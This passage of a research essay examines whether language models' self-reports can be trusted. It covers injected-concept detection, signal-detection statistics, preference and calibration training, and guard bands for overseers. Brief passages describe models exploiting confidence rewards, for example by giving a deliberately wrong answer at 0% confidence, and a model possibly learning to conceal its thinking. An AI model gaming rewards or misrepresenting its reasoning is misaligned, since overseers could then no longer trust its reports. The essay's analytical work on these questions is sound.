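| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The trained models raised no false alarms in 125 runs without an injection, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below 2.4%. Qwen 2.5 32B's sensitivity (d′) after training is therefore at least 3.7. If training had only lowered the model's criterion for reporting an injection, the original model would have had the same d′, and its hit rate of 7.9% would imply at most about two false alarms in ten million runs. Training much more likely raised the model's sensitivity. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives at most seven false alarms in 10,000 runs, so a lower criterion could explain its whole improvement.

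The absence of false alarms may be partly luck. In a separate test that varied where in the prompt the injection was made, the trained Gemma model reported an injection in 4% to 6% of runs that had none. But even at the lowest detection rate in that test, 84% with 5% false alarms, its d′ is 2.6.

The trained Gemma model detected almost no injections below strength 1 but over 90% of them at strength 2. It missed the weak ones even though a sixth of the concept injections in its training data had a strength of 0.5. Perhaps a signal that weak was too hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in its activations. We can't say how much narrower its margin became, because the original model detected nothing at strengths from 1 to 8, so there is no detection curve to compare with the trained model's.

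### A boundary in direction

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested Gemma on vectors of the same length that they had computed by other methods. They compared each kind with the training vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. At a similarity of about 0.8 or more, Gemma detected 89% to 96% of injections. It detected 64% at 0.70, 1% to 3% at 0.29, and none for random directions.

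If Gemma responds only to the part of a vector that lies along its training directions, a vector with a similarity of 0.29 would need about 3.5 times the usual strength to produce the same response. Increasing the strength of such vectors would test this. If detection rose along the usual curve, the misses at the usual strength would be cases too close to the boundary, measured by the evidence Gemma uses. If detection stayed near zero, no increase in strength would make Gemma's "no" reliable for those vectors.

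Part of this boundary comes from the training data, which labelled random vectors as cases with no injected thought. The experimenters therefore counted Gemma's denials in these cases as correct, even though they had altered its activations. When Gemma says "I do not detect any injected thoughts", that may reliably rule out concept vectors like those in training but still be poor evidence that nobody has interfered.

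The training probably adapted a process that already existed. In both the original and the trained Gemma, the later layers transform injected vectors in a fairly predictable way. In the trained model, vectors for different concepts end up pointing in a similar direction, which makes a report of an injection more likely. When the experimenters put the original model's transformed vector into the trained model, the trained model didn't report an injection.

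This training badly damaged Gemma's general ability, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa could reduce the damage by applying only part of the change training had made to the weights.

| Share of the change applied | Detection | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 100% | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

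The Qwen models lost less. But when a model's score on school maths falls from 83% to 13%, "I can solve this" becomes false for most of the problems it used to be true of. Training one kind of self-report can therefore change the facts that another kind describes.

The ability to detect injections also didn't help the models resist them. When injected with a vector favouring a particular wrong answer, the trained Gemma gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original.

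### Why preference training helped

Developers usually turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gives the better and the worse reply, and r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this stage, DPO minimises

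ln(1 + e^(−βD)), where D = ln(p₁/r₁) − ln(p₂/r₂).

The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one, and β controls how strongly the difference affects training.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tested every public stage of OLMo 3.1 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often claimed to detect injections, but more often in sham runs than after real injections. After DPO, it detected some injections and raised almost no false alarms. To find out which part of DPO mattered, they trained the supervised version further in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs.

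| Further training | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO without r₁ and r₂ | +12.8 points |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" swapped | −21.8 points |

The improvement therefore seems to come from comparing better and worse replies. The subject of the pairs mattered much less, and training on code or multilingual pairs alone also produced some discrimination. The negative figures may be partly due to the scoring, because the judge counted incoherent replies as "no" and injections make replies less coherent.

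The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of sham runs and about 40% of runs with an injection. The released assistant version detected 38% of injections at strength 4 without false alarms. A stricter criterion alone would have reduced hits as well as false alarms, so this is good evidence that training made the reports more sensitive. The usual response to injections in the gate features behind Gemma's default "no" is also much weaker in the base model. However, the two versions received differently formatted prompts. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the base model themselves, hits exceeded false alarms by only 4.6 percentage points at best, so Google's other training probably matters too.

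Such training can also make judgements worse. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their assistant versions. Training after the base stage lowered d′ by 0.34 on average when the models judged whether German texts were written by humans or AI, although probes of their activations still separated the texts well. The same training improved several models' judgements of whether statements containing a negation were true. These are judgements about texts, not self-reports, but they illustrate how training can change how a model uses information it already has.

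### Did weakening refusal raise sensitivity?

Macar and colleagues' most striking improvement without training came from weakening Gemma's general tendency to refuse. At strength 2, hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, giving a d′ of 1.8 after the change. The d′ before the change is uncertain because it depends on the true false-alarm rate, which may be higher than the observed 0%.

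| True false-alarm rate before | d′ before | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | +0.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 | about 0 |
| 0.01% | 2.5 | −0.7 |

The data don't show whether sensitivity rose, stayed the same or fell. The usual correction for a rate of zero doesn't help, because the d′ it gives would depend on the number of sham runs (about 1.3 with 100 runs and 2.1 with 1,000).

More sham runs without a false alarm could not establish a rise in d′ either. About 300 such runs would rule out a true false-alarm rate above 1%, and 3,000 would rule out a rate above 0.1%, but a lower rate also means that d′ was higher before training. The experimenter needs to compare the logits or find a version of the question that produces some false alarms in the original model. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* describes the opposite problem, in an experiment where every model had a perfect hit rate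 and differences in d′ therefore reflected only false alarms.

Subtracting false alarms from hits doesn't separate a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion. With d′ fixed at 1.8, moving a very strict criterion to the midpoint raises the difference from about 10 points to 63. The intervention raised it from 10.8 points to 56.5.

Training models to talk differently about themselves had a similar but smaller effect. Macar and colleagues trained five assistant models with DPO on about 1,000 pairs of replies, in which the better reply affirmed some functional counterpart to human inner states and the worse one denied it. All five models then distinguished injections from shams better at strength 2. Pairs that rewarded an emotional style mostly increased false alarms, and pairs that rewarded hedging had no effect. None of these pairs involved an injection, so the models got no practice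 at recognising one. The simplest explanation is that the models became more willing to answer "yes", though as with DPO in general, the training might also have changed how they use the evidence.

### A learned vector

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every run, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts. The target responses either affirmed an injection and named it or denied that there was one. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms, and raised the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 54.7 points.

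The hit rate must have risen from at most 25.3% to at least 74.7%. If only the criterion had moved, and the true false-alarm rate was 1% afterwards, it would have been no more than two in a million beforehand. This makes a rise in sensitivity more likely here than it was for weakened refusal. But the calculation depends on the extreme tail of a normal curve, where the noisy-threshold model is least reliable.

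There is also reason to expect the learned vector to affect mainly the criterion. If a model's reading were a weighted sum of its activations, a vector that is always present would add the same amount to every reading, which is equivalent to moving the criterion. The vector could improve sensitivity only through nonlinear steps such as the gates. However, it improved naming by 21.9 points when the reply already began with a claim of detection, which a greater willingness to answer "yes" can't explain. Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly made Gemma more assertive about evidence it could already use.

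### Moving the criterion on purpose

Training can separate the two effects, at least for decisions about when to act. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves with activations shifted towards answering "yes". In separate runs, they trained the same models on the right answers to questions about physical tools. In the table, the slope of each fitted curve measures the model's sensitivity, and the crossing point is the evidence score at which the curve reaches 50%.

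| Model | Slope and crossing point before | After imitating the shifted copy | After training on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

Imitation training moved the crossing point without significantly changing any slope. It also made the models more willing to act on six other benchmarks, which helped where they had been too cautious and usually hurt or made little difference on the rest. Training on correct answers roughly doubled or tripled most of the slopes, but this gain didn't carry over to the other benchmarks, where models trained on shuffled answers changed about as much as those trained on correct ones.

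Correct labels can make answers worse on new material. In one of Laubrock's experiments, 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved a model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages. But the model then tended to rate human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones. Lowering the criterion couldn't reverse the order. The model had apparently learned a distinction that works for news but is reversed for chats.

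### Rewarding honest confidence

Training a model to state its confidence honestly requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to someone who states the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used one in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded replies more likely. If a model states a confidence of q, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. With a true chance p of being right, its average reward is

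p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best q is therefore p. An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Training has to reward correct answers as well as accurate confidence. Otherwise, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Even with a reward for correctness, replacing the squared error here with the logarithmic rule, which is also proper, would make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit confidence rewards in unintended ways on practical datasets.

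The same reward follows from the rule for deciding when to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t, and the model answers only when q is above the threshold t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a squared-error reward of this kind. Honest confidence is therefore useful at every threshold, whereas training with a single penalty teaches a model when to decline to answer at only one threshold. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a similar squared-error rule in supervised fine-tuning.

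An error of 50 percentage points in stated confidence lowers this reward by 0.25, but an error of 10 points lowers it by only 0.01. Training should therefore correct gross overconfidence first. If it succeeds, the remaining errors will mostly be small ones, which put a question on the wrong side of a boundary only when the model's success rate on it is already close to that boundary. A well-trained model's yes-or-no reports might then fit a margin for error better than an untrained model's.

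### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53 points | 40 points | 0.54 | 0.54 |
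| Rewarded only for right answers | 37 points | 46 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Also rewarded for honest confidence | 3 points | 21 points | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones carried over almost completely to new material, but calibration did not. This would happen if the model's stated confidence there were generally too high or generally too low. The pattern was less clear after training on maths, where AUROC fell from 0.67 on maths to 0.60 on other subjects and calibration error rose from 10 to 25 points.

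Some of the improvement on HotpotQA may have little to do with self-knowledge. The experimenters had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the prompts, and anyone reading a prompt could check whether something was missing. A separate classifier, judging the answers of a model rewarded only for being right, had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, close to the 0.69 of the model also rewarded for honest confidence. On maths, the classifier did better than that second model, with 0.78 against 0.67.

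Steyvers, Belem and Smyth used supervised fine-tuning instead in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). They sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the model agreed with itself, and worked out how accurate it usually was at that level of agreement. They then trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. On school maths, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 75 points to 4 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its answers became no more accurate across the three kinds of question used in training. Its stated confidence improved less on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions, which were absent from training.

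A higher AUROC does not necessarily mean that the model could judge its chances more precisely. Before training, most of its confidence figures were close to 85%, 90% or 95%. A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones but states 90% confidence for all of them has an AUROC of 0.5, and learning to use the rest of the scale would raise its AUROC.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Like comparing two injections, this choice doesn't depend on a criterion or on how a model uses numbers. Training on numerical confidence did not reliably improve these choices, and training on the choices did not reliably improve numerical confidence. If training had made one shared internal estimate more precise, we would expect both to improve. Training on both tasks together helped more broadly.

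### What to measure before and after

To find what training changed, an experimenter should give the original and trained models the same injections, at strengths from zero up, and record the logits of "yes" and "no". They should analyze each concept separately, because pooling concepts exaggerates the noise. On a plot of how often the model says "yes" against injection strength, a lower criterion for saying "yes" would shift the whole curve to the left and increase false alarms at zero, while less noise would make the curve steeper. If the original model never says "yes", the experimenter could still measure its noise by asking it which of two injections is stronger.

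The test should include concepts and directions absent from training. If the trained model responds only to the part of a vector along its training directions, its curves for different directions will separate when plotted against strength but coincide when plotted against strength multiplied by cosine similarity to the training directions. If the curves for some directions never rise, that would mean the trained model can't report those injections.

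For confidence, the experimenter should plot the model's stated confidence against its measured success rate, separately for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. A general change in caution would raise or lower the whole plot, while a more precise estimate would reduce the scatter among questions with the same success rate. If what the model learned works only for some subjects, the plots for different subjects will diverge after training. The experimenter also has to measure success rates again, because training may have changed which questions the model can answer.

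## How far can overseers rely on self-reports in the cases they ask about?

Overseers can probably rely on self-reports less in the cases they ask about than a model's average scores suggest. They can delegate the tasks that the model will clearly complete and keep those it will clearly fail, so they have most reason to ask "can you do this?" when the outcome is in doubt. If the model's reports have a margin for error, its answers are least reliable in those cases.

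### Why a benchmark can understate errors in use

Take the noisy threshold with its criterion at the boundary, where the error rate at a distance of t standard deviations is Φ(−t). If a benchmark's cases lie evenly between 5σ below the boundary and 5σ above it, the average error rate is

(1/5) ∫₀⁵ Φ(−t) dt ≈ 8%.

Now suppose an overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to rely on the model, asks only about cases within 1σ of the boundary. The average is then

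∫₀¹ Φ(−t) dt ≈ 32%.

The model and its noise are the same in both calculations. Cases within 1σ make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for 79% of its errors. A developer could truthfully say that the model's self-reports are 92% accurate on the benchmark, while an overseer who asks about the cases within 1σ finds almost one in three reports wrong.

Factories have a similar problem when they inspect their products. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's guide to checking measured items against a specification (JCGM, 2012) notes that the risk of a wrong decision depends on both what the factory makes and how accurately it measures. A factory that rarely makes items close to the permitted limit has few chances to misjudge one.

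The argument works only if errors cluster near the boundary. If a model were wrong 8% of the time at every distance from the boundary, asking only about doubtful cases would leave the error rate at 8%. Models also make large errors far from any boundary, so the rise from 8% to 32% is only an illustration.

### Do people ask about the borderline cases?

People seem to hold back tasks that they expect a model to fail. In METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2 hours. Anthropic (2026) estimated that in real use the equivalent length for Claude was about 3.5 hours when businesses' software called it directly, and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. One likely reason is that users bring tasks they are more confident will work. But users can also split a long task into steps and correct mistakes as they go, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The data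 also don't show when people ask a model about its own chances.

Overseers need to know roughly where the boundary is to ask about the right cases. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments, human experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. But tasks that are hard for people can be easy for a model. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments got wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore treats difficulty for humans and a model's expected success rate as separate quantities.

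An overseer with a poor sense of the boundary will also ask about some easy cases, which lowers the error rate. Suppose the overseer asks whenever their own estimate puts a case within 1σ of the boundary. If that estimate is as noisy as the model's reading, but its errors are independent, the model will be wrong in about 23% of the cases the overseer asks about. If the estimate is twice as noisy, the error rate is 14%. But if the overseer and the model judge by the same clues and make exactly the same errors, the rate is 32% again, and the overseer learns nothing new from the model's answer.

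The boundary also moves as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the success rate of its programming agent, Claude Code, on the company's most challenging internal tasks doubled between August and December 2025. An overseer who still relied in December on experience from August would have asked about tasks that had become routine and withheld some that had become worth trying.

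People don't always look more closely at harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Experienced users of Claude Code let it work without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

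The most serious failures may be ones that nobody asks about. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They recognised the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a task reduced success most where the models were most confident. Part of this pattern could arise because a model can't do worse on a task it never solves, so the paper also repeats the analysis without the tasks that models rarely solved. When a task looks easy to both the overseer and the model, the overseer has no reason to ask for a self-report.

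### Relying on an abstention

Abstentions deserve some trust because models' doubts often help identify wrong answers. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probability estimates for individual cases were typically poorly calibrated. In many tasks, though, the models were more accurate when their estimates were more extreme, so an overseer could use the estimates to decide which cases to leave to a person.

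Claude Code also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of its questions don't express doubt about its ability. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it was offering the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it was asking for missing credentials or access. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

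Abstention can depend heavily on a prompt's wording, as it did in Moon's experiments, so an overseer should check abstentions under the prompt they use. They could take a random sample of the questions the model declined, require an answer to each, and score the answers. If 60% are right and an answer is worth giving only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, the model was right on average to decline, though some of the questions may have been worth answering. The overseer also needs to check a sample of the answers the model gave freely, since a wrong answer can do far more harm than a needless abstention.

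### Relying on a claim of competence

People using leading models through standard interfaces can estimate confidence by asking the model to assess itself after a task, repeating the task, or asking another copy of the model to look for mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) goes too far in calling self-assessment the only method available to them. But asking takes little effort, and the answers aren't worthless, since most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested did better than chance at ranking tasks.

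One precaution is a guard band, the distance between the limit that matters and a stricter limit for acceptance. In JCGM's example, a police radar's readings have a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a speed limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

Factory inspectors often set the acceptance limit two standard uncertainties inside the permitted limit, a margin called a guard band. An item that measures exactly at the permitted limit has about a 50% chance of being unacceptable. The guard band lowers that chance to at most 2.3% for any item the inspector accepts, but it also makes the inspector reject more good items.

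An overseer could treat "I can do this" the same way. Suppose a task is suitable for the model only if its chance of success is at least 70%, and the model's estimate of that chance has a standard error of 8 percentage points. With a guard band of 2σ, or 16 points, the overseer would accept only estimates of 86% or more. The table shows the results of this rule for the two sets of cases in the selection argument.

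| Cases | Acceptance limit | Suitable tasks accepted | Unsuitable tasks as a share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5σ of the boundary | At the boundary | 92% | 8% |
| Within 5σ of the boundary | 2σ above it | 60% | 0.3% |
| Within 1σ of the boundary | At the boundary | 68% | 32% |
| Within 1σ of the boundary | 2σ above it | 7% | 10% |

Among borderline tasks, the guard band rejects 93% of the suitable ones, and a tenth of those it accepts are still unsuitable. The 2.3% maximum assumes that the inspector knew little about an item before measuring it. An overseer who asks only about doubtful tasks has already excluded the very easy ones, so a high estimate is more likely to be an overestimate. For an estimate 2σ above the boundary, the chance that the task is unsuitable rises from 2.3% to about 14%. Many of these mistakes do little harm, however, because a model completes a task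 just below the boundary almost as often as one just above it.

A guard band does not catch confident errors, because those estimates are high enough to pass. Suppose an overseer asks about 1,000 tasks. Of these, 950 lie within 1σ of the boundary, and 50 are impossible tasks that the model rates far above the acceptance limit. Without a guard band, the overseer accepts about 525 tasks, of which 200 are unsuitable. With one, the overseer accepts about 89, of which 54 are unsuitable, including all 50 impossible tasks. The guard band reduces the number of unsuitable tasks accepted, but raises their share of all accepted tasks from about 38% to 60%.

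The coding experiments by Kaddour and colleagues resemble this more than a noisy threshold. In ordinary reviews of finished work, 72% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher. When Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were close to 100%, only about 20% of the attempts had succeeded, so no acceptance limit would have made its estimates reliable.

The model's track record is a better check against consistent overconfidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers a problem and states its confidence, then revises that figure after being shown the most similar problems from its past, the confidence it stated for each, and whether it was right. The record needs to be fairly long, since with ten past problems and a true success rate of 70%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The past problems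 also have to closely resemble the new one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that performance varied greatly between tasks based on the same dataset, and that models' ratings of their own skill from a task description were comparatively unreliable.

An overseer can also correct a model's confidence estimates without involving the model. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve relating GPT-5.2-Codex's stated confidence to its actual results, its calibration error fell from 42 points to 1. But this kind of correction can't improve the ranking of attempts, and the model's estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. Most corrected estimates would therefore be close to its average success rate of 35%, so they would be well calibrated but of little help in choosing which work to accept.

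Asking several models isn't much of a safeguard if they make the same mistakes. Before the attempts, the three models in that experiment agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs in the finished work, the models agreed 44% of the time, and 38% of their shared predictions were right.

Looking for bugs can also produce a claim the overseer can check. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small code change an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to find problems gave it 25% and pointed out that another part of the program would leave the new information out of its output. A programmer can verify that by reading the code. Reviews that looked for problems cost an average of $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews. Where automatic tests exist, running them provides better evidence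 than either reviewer's estimate.

### Relying on an introspective report

Claude's claim to notice an implanted concept is stronger evidence than its denial. In Lindsey's results, Claude Opus 4.1 detected implanted concepts about 20% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was probably below 3%. At those rates, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a concept is present by at least six, while a "no" lowers them by only about a fifth.

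Even a "yes" could usually be wrong if the state is rare. If it is present in one conversation in a hundred, only about 6% of the model's claims to notice it would be true with a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 67% at a rate of 0.1%. To rely on such claims, an overseer needs far more sham runs than Lindsey's 100, with the same wording and the same kind of state. The overseer would also need independent evidence, perhaps from a probe of the activations, because outside experiments nobody knows in advance which states are present.

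A true report can also come with a false explanation. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of Lindsey's research, describes an experiment in which researchers made Claude write "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. Claude typically apologised and called it an accident. When they injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, Claude said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Claude's answer evidently depended on its internal state, but that state was misleading evidence about how the word had got there.

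### How much weight should such testimony have?

Anthropic thinks Claude has some genuine introspective awareness, but calls it "highly unreliable". The company thinks even unreliable introspection could be useful, for example in helping a model recognise that someone has bypassed its safety training. It also warns that a model that understands its own thinking might learn to misrepresent or conceal it. In that case, more accurate introspection would not guarantee more honest reports.

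Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people treat models' statements inconsistently. They challenge a model's statements about history, accept its corrections and cite it, much as they would with a human informant. But they dismiss a model's claim to find a problem interesting because a machine made it. They also tend to believe a model's denials of having feelings, although training shapes denials as much as affirmations. Even sincere denials can be wrong, as when patients with depersonalisation disorder report having no real inner life while clearly still having experiences.

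The strongest objection is that we can check a model's claims about history but not its claims about experience. Petruzella accepts this difference, but replies that we believe other people's reports of their experiences without an external check, and that indirect checks on models may become possible. He proposes giving a model's affirmations and denials equal weight at first, comparing them with behaviour and internal evidence, deciding in advance what would change one's mind, and reassessing each new version.

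Giving affirmations and denials equal weight is a reasonable starting point, though Petruzella's criticism mainly concerns claims about feelings and experience. He notes that researchers already take reports of uncertainty seriously. For implanted concepts, experimenters have measured the error rates, so they don't have to weight the two equally. In Claude's case, the rates justify giving more weight to affirmations, whereas the bias he describes favours denials. But the rates concern only whether a concept is present, so they don't support a claim to enjoy thinking about it.

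In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova objects that introspection requires a lasting subject and that current language models lack one. Each step of a conversation is a separate computation, possibly in a different data centre, linked to the others mainly by the written record of the chat. In her view, this record can't replace the memories and lasting beliefs that make someone the same person over time. She compares a model's reports to a fictional character's diary, which can describe a rich inner life that nobody has.

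Because some people might reply that a subject could exist for just a moment, Zakharova also makes a separate argument about whose state a report describes. Someone who feels hungry may misjudge the feeling but can't wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. A model that infers its temperature setting from its own writing can be wrong about whose setting it is, because it could make the same inference from another model's writing. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models'. Models failed a closely related test, the temperature experiment by Song, Lederman and colleagues.

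If Zakharova is right, a model's reports about itself aren't introspective self-knowledge, however accurate they are. An overseer could still rely on them as people rely on a smoke alarm, which has no self but can have known error rates. Her point about public evidence matters more in practice, because a report based only on visible text gives an overseer nothing that another reader of the text couldn't provide. This is less of a problem for reports of implanted concepts, because the text is the same whether or not a concept was injected.

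A model has no lasting subject, so the copy that produces the claim "I can do this" may not be the copy that does the work. "I" can therefore refer only to a particular version with particular settings. If the version or settings change, the overseer has to measure again how reliable the model's claims are.
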